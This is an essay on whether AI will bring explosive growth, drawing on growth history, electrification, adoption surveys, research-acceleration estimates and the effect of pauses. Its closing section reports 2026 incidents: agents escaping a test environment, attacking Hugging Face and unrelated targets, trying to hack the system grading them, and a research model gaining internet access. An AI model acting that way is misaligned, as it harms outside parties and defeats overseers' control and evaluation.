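Both readings depend on estimates of output thousands of years ago. Ben Garfinkel is the main critic of those estimates. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he examines the claim that the world economy grew faster as it got larger, from the start of farming until the twentieth century. The economist Michael Kremer made that claim in a well-known 1993 paper.

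Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Most other early estimates are also very unreliable, and the best-supported ones fit the theory slightly badly. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but finds almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, so it could equally have been a one-off change.

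A 50% change to one population estimate is enough to remove the early acceleration. Kremer's series has world population rising from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. It doubled about every 1,850 years before the year 1 and every 1,130 years afterwards, so growth seems to speed up. If the population in the year 1 was really 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slows down instead.

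Garfinkel also criticises Kremer's theory. When one of its key parameters is estimated from more recent data, the theory may no longer predict ever-faster growth. It probably also overstates how much innovation contributed to early growth.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted in a reply to Garfinkel that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use. He thought this removed only one piece of the evidence for continuous acceleration. He argued that growth clearly sped up after 1500, when the data are best, and that a model with a few constant growth rates fits those centuries badly. He added that a model with several growth modes has more parameters to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, and that the belief in separate revolutions comes partly from the same guesswork that Garfinkel rejects. Another participant found the sudden changes easier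 to believe because they had specific causes, while the feedback between people and ideas seemed vague.

Garfinkel also doubted that a model with one variable and a few constants could describe ten thousand years of complicated history. A commenter in the same discussion replied that simple forecasts which ignore the details of a case often do better than detailed ones, at least over short periods. This gives Roodman's method some support, but his forecast covers most of a century.

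Christiano's case for continuous acceleration since 1500 is strong, but it is much less useful for forecasting growth now, because the acceleration stopped in the twentieth century. Halperin thinks people's expectations about the future depend mainly on whether they start from the last 150 years of steady growth or the much longer record of rising growth. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) likewise suggests that the two groups disagree more because of their starting beliefs than their beliefs about AI. Knowing what made growth speed up the first time, and whether AI can do something similar, would help settle the question.

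### How Britain escaped the limits of its land

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo all lived through part of the Industrial Revolution, and all ruled out prolonged growth. They had an excellent reason, according to an article on the economics site VoxEU. Food, cloth, timber and horse fodder all came from land, and the supply of land was fixed. As the population grew, each extra worker would have less land and produce less.

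Growth accounting can show how much this mattered. If capital grows in step with the population and the amount of land is fixed, then

growth in output per head = TFP growth − (land's share of income × population growth)

Crafts gives land a share of 0.15 between 1800 and 1830, when the workforce grew by 1.3% a year. Scarce land therefore reduced growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year. If land's share had still been 0.4, as it might be in a farming economy, the reduction would have been about 0.5 points. The difference of 0.3 points is about equal to the annual growth in output per worker in those years.

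The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that Britain's growth took off mainly because coal and steam replaced land. In its data, population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750, but land rents stayed almost flat. Rents should have soared if the economy still depended on land. Between 1600 and 1800, cities and early industry had grown, but scarce land had held them back. The essay contrasts industrialization with the invention of farming, which raised productivity about as much but left people just as dependent on land.

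The essay probably gives steam too much credit for the early years. On Crafts's figures, steam added only 0.02% a year to growth in output per worker before 1830. Coal had begun replacing firewood as a source of heat long before then, which freed woodland for other uses. Steam's main contribution at first was to drain the coal mines. Britain also used other countries' land by importing cotton and food.

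The escape from land also can't explain all of modern growth. In the formula, it can raise growth in output per head only until the last term reaches zero. After that, incomes keep rising only if TFP does. The escape therefore does more to explain how Britain fed and employed a fast-growing population without getting poorer than to explain why incomes kept rising for the next two centuries.

### Whether AI could do the same for labour

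Labour is the scarce input today, because companies can build more factories and computers but cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI did most of the work, output could grow as fast as people could build machines and data centres.

The same accounting suggests how much difference this could make. Suppose the number of workers is constant and everything else in production is capital. In the long run capital grows about as fast as output, which gives

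growth in output per head = TFP growth / labour's share of income

With TFP growth of 1.2% a year and a labour share of 60%, income grows by 2% a year, much as it does now. If labour's share fell to 30%, growth would double to 4%. Growth of 20% would require a labour share of 6%, or 12% if TFP growth also doubled because AI sped up research. This formula sets no fixed upper limit on growth from an escape from labour, unlike the escape from land. In reality, other inputs that are hard to expand, such as land and minerals, would become the constraint.

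Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, agree that standard economic theory allows an explosion of this kind, and they think AI's abilities are already growing explosively. But they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years and think 4–5% is a more reasonable baseline. By the formula above, 4–5% growth would require labour's share to fall to 24–30% if TFP growth stayed the same.

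They list five conditions that would all have to hold for double-digit growth. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy, and AI would have to automate research so that technology improved explosively. Firms would have to invest and find buyers for the extra output. The gains would have to survive AI-driven cyberattacks. Finally, people would have to keep spending heavily on the things AI produces. If they instead spend their extra income on care from other people, or other things that machines cannot fully supply, labour's share of income stays high and growth stays slow.

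Moll and Imas also recommend thinking first about the level of income, then about its growth rate. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10–15% a year. Moll and Imas have bet money that growth in American output per head will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

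### Evidence to watch

If AI is replacing labour in the way coal replaced land, the change should be visible in what producers spend money on. *Explosive growth from substitution* proposes tracking AI's share of the economy and the share of AI revenue that ends up as wages. Growth would be explosive only if AI became most of the economy while using very little labour. So far in the 2020s, labour's share of income in the economy as a whole has not fallen much.

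The wage figure has to cover the whole supply chain, including chip factories, construction and electricity. Suppose an AI company spends 10% of its revenue on wages and 60% on chips and power, and its suppliers spend 30% of their revenue on wages. Labour then receives at least 28% of the company's revenue, nearly three times the share that goes to its own employees. According to the essay, there is no known serious estimate for the real AI industry, though researchers could make one now without guessing what AI will be able to do.

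Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth. As of 1 July 2026, it found no decisive evidence that such growth was under way. That counts against explosive growth having already begun, but it is weaker evidence about the next decade, because a fast-growing industry adds little to total growth while it is small. An industry that doubles every two years grows by about 41% a year. When it makes up 1% of the economy, it adds about 0.4 percentage points to growth, which is easy to miss among the usual ups and downs. At 10% of the economy, it adds about 4 points. Its share would rise from 1% to 10% in less than seven years if the rest of the economy stayed the same size.

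A low wage share could also be misleading. When chips are scarce, sellers can charge far more than the chips cost to make, and the profits shrink labour's share even if production needs as many workers as before. Better evidence would be an AI industry that kept growing much faster than its workforce, including its suppliers' workers, while chip prices and profit margins fell.

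## Whether AI will spread as slowly as steam and electricity

Even an AI that could do most people's work would raise output only as fast as people put it to use. Many writers expect this to take decades, because it did for steam and electricity. Their argument has four premises:

1. The first versions of a general-purpose technology are poor, costly or suited to only a few jobs.
2. To get most of the benefit, users have to rebuild their plant and reorganise their work.
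3. The improving and rebuilding take decades.
4. AI resembles steam and electricity in these respects.

Jason Crawford makes this argument in the 2024 Roots of Progress essay. Besides steam, he cites the electric motor, which took about fifty years to transform factories. He doesn't expect AI's eventual effect to be small and thinks sustained growth above 10% a year is possible. He also accepts that industry spread faster than farming had.

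The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will spread slowly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity, not trivial. They describe a process in which researchers improve AI models, companies turn the models into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. They argue that different things limit the speed of each stage, so faster progress in models does not speed up the later stages much.

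They have since said more about how they could be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, conceded in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that it automates the research that improves it. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, said their framework is correct "unless and until" such a break occurs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will test how close AI is to that point. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

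### From one motor to hundreds

Electrification is the best evidence for the slow-diffusion argument, because electric motors worked well long before factories got much out of them.

In 1900, most factories ran on one large steam engine. Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email* describes how the engine turned overhead shafts, and belts and pulleys carried the power down to closely packed machines. The shafts had to turn whenever any machine was running. If friction in the shafts and belts used 20 horsepower, running a 2-horsepower lathe by itself would take 22 horsepower from the engine. Machines had to stand close to a shaft, even if that didn't suit the order of the work. Many factories had several storeys, which kept the shafts short, and needed heavy frames to support the shafts.

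Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with one large electric motor and keeping everything else. This saved little, because the shafts and belts still wasted power and determined the factory's layout. Some then divided the machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and a short shaft. Finally, factories put a separate motor on each machine, which engineers called unit drive.

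With unit drive, the lathe working late needs only its own 2 horsepower. The larger gains came from redesigning the building. Without overhead shafts, a factory could spread over one floor under a light roof, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. Cranes could travel where the belts had been. One part of the factory could also stop for repairs or changes while the rest kept running.

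### Paul David's forty years

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to the History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Yet in 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. These figures come from Buteau's summary of *The Dynamo and the Computer*, a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David. Electric motors did not supply half of factories' power until about 1920, roughly forty years after the first power stations.

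To explain why computers had not yet raised productivity, David argued that electricity had once been just as disappointing. Electric power was expensive until utilities grew and cut their prices, and owners of sound steam-powered factories had little reason to scrap them. Fast-growing industries such as tobacco and electrical machinery therefore switched first, because they were putting up new buildings anyway.

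The wait for old buildings to wear out could explain much of the delay by itself. Suppose factories last forty years and owners electrify only when they rebuild. One factory in forty would switch to electricity each year, so half would have switched after twenty years. This is close to what happened between 1899 and 1920, though new factories in growing industries also added to the total.

The benefit came in the 1920s, when total factor productivity (TFP) in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the previous decade. David calculated that growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of this acceleration. The calculation doesn't prove that motors caused that share, because the industries that installed the most motors were often also building modern plants and adopting assembly lines. But unit drive made some of those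 changes possible, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs.

The forty-year figure also depends on the starting date. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) dates electricity's first usable product to 1896, when a line began carrying power from Niagara Falls. About 24 years later, factories got half their power from electric motors. Computers took about as long, or less, to raise productivity growth. In the United States, it rose from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3% in the decade after 1995, a date 24 years after the first microprocessor and 18 years after the first mass-market personal computers.

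Steam's lag was about 80 years by Crafts's count, so each of these technologies paid off sooner than the one before. Kishtainy concludes in an article for the IMF that society has become better at harnessing new technologies. David, too, did not think every technology would take forty years, and he stressed in *Computer and Dynamo* that such transitions depend on circumstances and on the order in which things happen. Electrification is strong evidence that some lag is likely for AI, but weak evidence that the lag will last decades.

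### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can seem to fall while firms reorganise. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call this pattern the Productivity J-Curve because measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. For three years, five of them stop making goods and work out how to use a new technology. Output falls to $9.5 million a year, and official statistics show a 5% fall in productivity. The firm is investing about $500,000 a year in better methods, but the statistics do not count this as output. In the fourth year the five workers go back to making goods, and the new methods raise the firm's output to $11 million. Measured productivity rises by nearly 16%, although the new methods are only 10% better than the old ones. Part of that 10% is a return on the $1.5 million of uncounted investment.

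For a whole economy, the error is roughly

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth ≈ (s_H × g_H) − (s_I × g_I)

where s_I is unmeasured investment as a share of output and g_I is how much faster it grows than measured output. The investment builds up hidden capital, which earns a share s_H of income and grows at a rate g_H. Suppose that unmeasured investment is 2% of output and growing 30% a year faster than the rest, while hidden capital earns 1% of income and grows by 20%. Measured TFP growth is then 0.4 percentage points too low. Later, when the investment has levelled off relative to output and the hidden capital earns 5% of income and still grows by 6%, measured growth is 0.3 points too high.

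Brynjolfsson and his colleagues estimated that by the end of 2017, American total factor productivity was about 16% higher than official figures showed, after correcting for hidden investment connected with computers. AI may need even more hidden investment. A blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes an argument that AI's lag could be longer than that of earlier technologies, because uses such as robotics and self-driving cars require so many further inventions, investments and regulations.

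Weak productivity figures could be due to the J-curve or to a technology that doesn't help much. A measure of the money and time that firms spend on retraining staff and changing procedures would be better evidence. The huge sums going into chips and data centres can't substitute for that measure, because official statistics already count most of them as investment.

### How many people use AI

The number of people who use AI has grown extremely fast. How deeply firms use it and how much it affects output are two separate measures.

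*Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) argues that steam and electricity took decades to spread, while digital networks can distribute AI almost instantly. Its evidence is that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within two months of launch. The paper is right about distribution, because AI reaches people on phones and computers they already own, while a mill owner had to buy an engine and a building to put it in.

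Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use an ability, for how long and for what. The popular chart of ChatGPT's first two months compares it with social networks, which are of little use until a person's friends join, and with Spotify, which at first required an invitation. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that a year later, ChatGPT had only about 200 million users. This objection is weaker, because OpenAI was reporting about 700 million weekly users by August 2025, the month before the guide appeared.

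Surveys of workers allow a fairer comparison. Esposito and Zhang count the years from what they consider the first usable version of each technology:

| Technology | Counted from | Share of employed American adults using it for work |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16, 56% after 26 |
| Internet | 1995 | 16% after 2 years, 26% after 5, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

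By this measure, which dates AI from the language model GPT-2, AI has spread about as fast as the internet and much faster than computers. But hardly anyone used GPT-2 at work. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 instead, AI has spread faster than both. It reached 45% of workers in about three and a half years, while computers reached 25% three years after the IBM PC's release in 1981, and the internet took six years to reach 42%.

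In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, the historian of technology Vinsel (2026) describes AI adoption as so normal that it is boring. That may be fair compared with recent software, but people are taking up AI far faster than they took up steam.

### How deeply firms use it

Firms have adopted AI more slowly than workers have. The US Census Bureau found that 3.7% of businesses with employees were using AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, and 10% in October 2025. The next month it began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure was 17%. By October 2026 it had reached 24%. The jump from 10% to 17% comes mostly from the new question, so the figures before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

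On the broader question, the share rose by seven percentage points in eleven months. If it keeps rising at that pace, half of American firms will use AI by early 2030. But a firm that drafts a few emails with AI counts as much as one that has redesigned all its work. The measure is therefore closer to counting factories with any electric motor than factories with unit drive.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide gives other signs of shallow use. In a survey, most American doctors said they used AI, but many used it for jobs such as transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. The guide also reports that almost a year after ChatGPT introduced "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day.

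The history of the thinking models also supports the other side. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think for longer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said within days that daily use of thinking models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to its standard paid plan. A design change overcame much of the barrier in less than a week because users didn't have to learn anything or change how they worked. Changing how a hospital makes diagnoses would require staff to do both.

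### Jobs and output

The evidence on jobs is mixed. Esposito and Zhang of micro1, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, review the main studies. Danish records show no effect on workers' earnings or hours two years after they adopted AI, and are precise enough to rule out changes of more than 2%. But in the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to others. The data firm Revelio Labs put the gap at 20% for the youngest workers and 7% for workers of all ages by August 2026. Some of this could come from higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom, both of which also date from 2022.

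Comparisons of whole industries show no clear effect of AI on jobs so far. Esposito and Zhang compare 72 American industries between late 2022 and early 2026. Existing workplaces lost slightly more jobs in industries more exposed to AI, but the difference was 1.1 percentage points with a standard error of 1.9, so it could easily be due to chance.

In their economic model, if AI made computing 50% more efficient in a single step, working hours would immediately fall by about 4.6%. If the same gain were spread over seven years, hours would never fall by more than about 0.23%, and they would recover by the end of that period. Total employment has not fallen suddenly, which is evidence against an abrupt change on that scale, but employment data can't distinguish a gradual change from no change.

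Survey data also allow a rough estimate of AI's effect on output. In a November 2024 survey, the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that workers who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their working hours on average. If the 45% who used it in spring 2026 saved as much, AI was freeing about 2.4% of all working hours. With labour earning 60% of income, 2.4% more labour would raise output by about 1.5%. Spread over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.4% a year, roughly what Crafts estimates for steam at its peak between 1850 and 1870.

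This estimate may be too high, because people tend to be poor judges of the time they save and may not spend it on more work. The Danish study found no change in hours or pay. The estimate could also be too low, because AI was much better in 2026 than in 2024. National statistics cannot yet show whether it is right. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. That is also consistent with an extra 0.4% a year, which is smaller than the usual variation from one year to the next.

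### Whether AI is still crude and expensive

The first premise of the slow-diffusion argument was more accurate when Crawford wrote in 2024 than it is now. He said that AI had little memory and could barely plan or check facts, and that the need to fix these weaknesses would make the transition gradual. Within two years, AI agents could work for long periods on some kinds of task without getting stuck, as Kapoor and Narayanan accepted when they reviewed a demonstration by Google. By comparison, steam engines took about 38 years on average to halve their use of coal.

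The price of a given level of AI ability has also fallen sharply. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reports that the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 99%. By comparison, the cost of a steam horsepower for a Manchester mill fell by 80% between 1800 and 1910. The newest AI models cost far more than 7 cents per million tokens, and an agent can use millions of tokens on one job, so a firm's total bill may still rise.

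Poor reliability remains a better reason to expect delay. If a job has n steps and AI gets each one right with probability r, it completes the whole job correctly with probability

rⁿ

as long as the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. A 20-step job then succeeds 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time at 99%. Even 82% may not be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a food-delivery app that works only 80% of the time. But the same formula means that small improvements can make AI useful for a long job quite suddenly.

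### Whether users have to reorganise

Software companies are a good test of whether businesses must reorganise to benefit from AI, because they adopted it early and have no factories to rebuild. Narayanan says that AI now writes nearly all the code at many of these companies, but that they release software only moderately faster and that the people who use it have not clearly benefited. People still decide what to build, check the results and settle disagreements.

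Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to calculate how much a whole process speeds up when only part of it does. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

times as fast. If writing code is 30% of the work and becomes ten times as fast, the company works 1.37 times as fast as before. Even instant coding would bring this to only 1.43. If AI could do 90% of the work ten times as fast, the company would work more than five times as fast.

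People who expect rapid change think AI will take over the rest of the work too. *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that the central disagreement is over whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, by the philosopher Williams (2026), describes the view that superintelligent AI would transform the world very soon after it arrived, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change people's lives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an International Monetary Fund meeting in October 2026 to expect significant, rapid change, in a speech reprinted in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

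Unlike electric motors, AI can already help reorganise the workplaces that adopt it, by writing instructions, converting old records and training staff. If AI could do all of the reorganising, its most important difference from electricity would be in the second premise, not the first. Slow early effects would then be a poor guide to later ones, as the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues. But so far AI has mostly helped people do parts of this work, and managers still have to decide on the changes and persuade staff to accept them.

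New firms can avoid much of this work, just as new factories could start with unit drive. One study that Esposito and Zhang cite finds that the release of ChatGPT raised the number of new firms by more than 10% in industries where AI helps most with starting a business, and another finds an increase of about 20%. But new firms take a long time to become a large part of the economy. By 1998, American firms that had first hired staff in 1978 or later had 42% of all jobs. With 20% more workers at these firms and the same number at older ones, the share would have been about 47%. Jobs may be a poor guide this time, because a firm that relies on AI could produce a lot with few workers.

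### Obstacles outside the technology

Some obstacles to AI's spread would remain even if it could do every task well. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that medical research includes large experiments on people, which society should not let AI run by itself. Making a model more capable would not give it permission to run them. This counts against theahura's claim that the whole dispute is about AI's abilities.

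Old institutions can also keep old technology in use at great expense. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century equipment, although the drawbacks are obvious. Where a mistake can kill someone or lead to a lawsuit, professional rules and liability give people good reason to delay adopting new technology. Kapoor and colleagues add that regulation can delay technology even when it is safer, and cite resistance to self-driving cars. They don't treat these limits as permanent. If AI finds new drugs faster than anyone can test them, they think the next step is to ask how to speed up testing.

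Physical work is another limit on how fast AI can spread. Lambert puts knowledge work at roughly half of the American economy, and thinks AI will soon be as fundamental to it as electricity. In the other half, people build houses, move goods and care for patients. AI can plan some of this work immediately, but doing it requires robots. Factories have to make those robots and owners have to buy and maintain them, much as they did with steam engines.

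AI also needs electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expects their consumption to more than double by 2030. Power stations and transmission lines often take longer to build than data centres. A power shortage would limit how many agents firms could run all day, but people could still try AI, since a short answer uses little electricity. It would therefore affect how heavily AI is used more than how many people use it.

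Many people also object to having data centres nearby. Lambert says the issue has become central in politics, partly because of older grievances against big technology companies. He thinks AI's benefits are too indirect to win opponents over, and worries that the backlash could do to AI what opposition did to American nuclear power. A town that rejects a data centre does less damage than one that keeps a finished reactor closed, because the developer can build elsewhere and still serve the same customers. The delay would be much longer if most places with enough electricity also refused.

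## Whether an accident or a pause can delay AI

In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped part of its AI development, and Anthropic postponed training its next model. How much such stops delay the whole field depends on who else continues and how much work continues inside the company that stops. It also matters that AI now does some of the research that improves AI, whereas steam engines helped improve steam engines much less.

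### Research feedback in steam

Steam engines drained the coal mines that fuelled them, and later drove machinery in the workshops that built them. Better engines directly saved only a little of a mine's coal. A mine 600 feet deep that raised ten pounds of water for every pound of coal would need 6,000 foot-pounds of work per pound of coal. At the average duty of 1769, a Newcomen engine got about 67,000 foot-pounds from a pound of coal, so it would have burned about 9% of the mine's output. A Cornish engine with a duty of 50 million foot-pounds per bushel would have burned about 1%. The Cornish engine would have left the mine with about 9% more coal to sell, and no later engine could have added more than about another 1%.

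Pumps also let miners reach deeper seams, which kept coal plentiful and gave owners less reason to pay for a better engine. The Caprington colliery and many Lancashire mills kept wasteful engines because their fuel was cheap, so this part of the loop probably slowed improvement in the places with the most coal.

Each new engine gave engineers a chance to try something, and progress in Cornwall faded when orders declined. But people had to think of each change, test it and compare the results. A more efficient engine did not make its designers think faster, and coal use per horsepower-hour fell by only about 1.8% a year on average.

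### METR's estimate for Anthropic

AI agents now write code, run experiments and monitor training runs at the companies that build AI. Better AI can therefore speed up research, which produces better AI sooner. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly for this reason.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

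The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

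METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have been about 1.2 without the extra help from AI. This estimate is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

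People have sped up AI progress this much before by finding a better method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024, roughly when developers began building reasoning models. AI agents could do very little research at the time. METR's comparison period starts at about the same point, so the newer acceleration is in addition to the 2024 one. Another new method could still explain some of the newer acceleration.

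The shape of the trend is also open to dispute. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph, found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4.

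Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers go faster. METR's staff saw that evidence and still concluded that the pace had about doubled, which is a reason to give their estimate more weight than the public graph alone would justify.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures what the company's agents can do without help. In October 2026 they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

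Finishing twice as many tasks does not make research twice as fast. Suppose a researcher's whole job consisted of such tasks, and checking the agents' work took no time. Handing over 23% of the tasks, as in March, would make the researcher 1.3 times as productive as working without agents. Handing over 46%, as in October, would raise that to 1.85 times, a gain of a little over 40% since March. The real gain could be smaller, because checking takes time, or larger, because an agent that fails may still do useful work. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the success rate can rise simply because they learn what agents are good at.

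The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* gives a more dramatic figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. That figure measures how long the agents run, which is weak evidence of how much they achieve.

Agents are weakest at deciding what is worth doing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests of public models and added more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI tests for METR, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If people still have to choose the research directions, their judgement limits how fast the loop can run.

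### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earns a good score. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

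Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published this figure for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He hopes rival developers will use the measure to agree on safety limits. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results for models from GPT-3.5 onwards, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

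AI's help with research is only one possible cause of the fast decline in loss. Another forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. This is consistent with the loss figures. Loss fell by roughly 0.07 between GPT-3.5 and February 2026. If almost all of that came before a two-year stall, the earlier rate was about 0.06 a year, and catching up would lower loss by about 0.12. At the new rate, the loss of OpenAI's models would fall by that much in nine months. If this explanation is right, the decline should soon slow.

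Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that a model learns afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning. Capability indices also do not show the sharp break that loss does. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's hypothesis to explain this difference is that some models gain more than others from writing longer answers. Sevenfold is therefore a poor estimate of how much faster AI as a whole is improving. The evidence from Anthropic, which points to about twofold, comes closer to measuring that.

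### What feedback does to a delay

Fast progress might seem to make every lost week more costly. In one sense it does not. Suppose that the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is:

dC/dt = f(C)

where C is capability and f rises with C because better AI speeds up research. If all work stops for a time D, C stays where it was. When work resumes, the field is in exactly the position it left, so it follows the same path D later. A six-week stop makes every later milestone six weeks late, whether capability doubles in four months or forty years.

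The gap in capability on a given day does depend on speed. If capability doubles every T, the shortfall is

1 − 2^(−D/T).

If AI capability doubles every year, a six-week stop leaves it about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been, and if it doubles every four months, about 21% lower. In METR's tests of recent models, the length of tasks that AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. On that trend, a developer that would have had a model capable of ten-hour tasks has one capable of about eight-hour tasks instead. The same delay therefore gives a rival that kept working a larger advantage when progress is fast.

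Faster progress shortens the recovery when an accident destroys work. If a company loses 10% of its capability, regaining it takes about eight weeks when capability doubles every year, but less than three when it doubles every four months.

A small but lasting slowdown can delay research as much as a temporary stop. At 90% of normal speed, a year's research takes about 40 days longer, almost the same delay as a six-week pause. An estimate of how much a company has slowed down should therefore account for how many people and chips it has moved to other work, as well as the length of its pauses.

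All this assumes that everything stops. If chips keep improving while research is on hold, the delay is shorter. At steady rates of progress,

delay = length of the stop × share of progress that stopped.

If new methods account for half of all progress and more computing power accounts for the other half, pausing only research for six weeks delays progress by three weeks. By the same kind of calculation, a ten-year delay in steam amounts to a year and a half of lost economic growth.

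Rivals also limit the delay. Suppose the leading company stops for a time D, and its nearest rival is a time L behind and progressing at the same rate. The rival reaches the leader's level after L, so the most advanced AI is delayed by the shorter of D and L. If the rival is one month behind, the field loses one month whether the leader stops for six weeks or two years. Unlike the independent teams in the earlier model, which succeed by chance, the rival here is already following the same path as the leader.

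### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in which its agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in response. On 18 August the company had announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning.

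The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

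OpenAI would have lost only about 25 days even if all its work had stopped during both pauses. It lost less because the first pause covered only some training, and research that did not need the affected models could continue. Both accidents changed how OpenAI works, but the company resumed within weeks each time.

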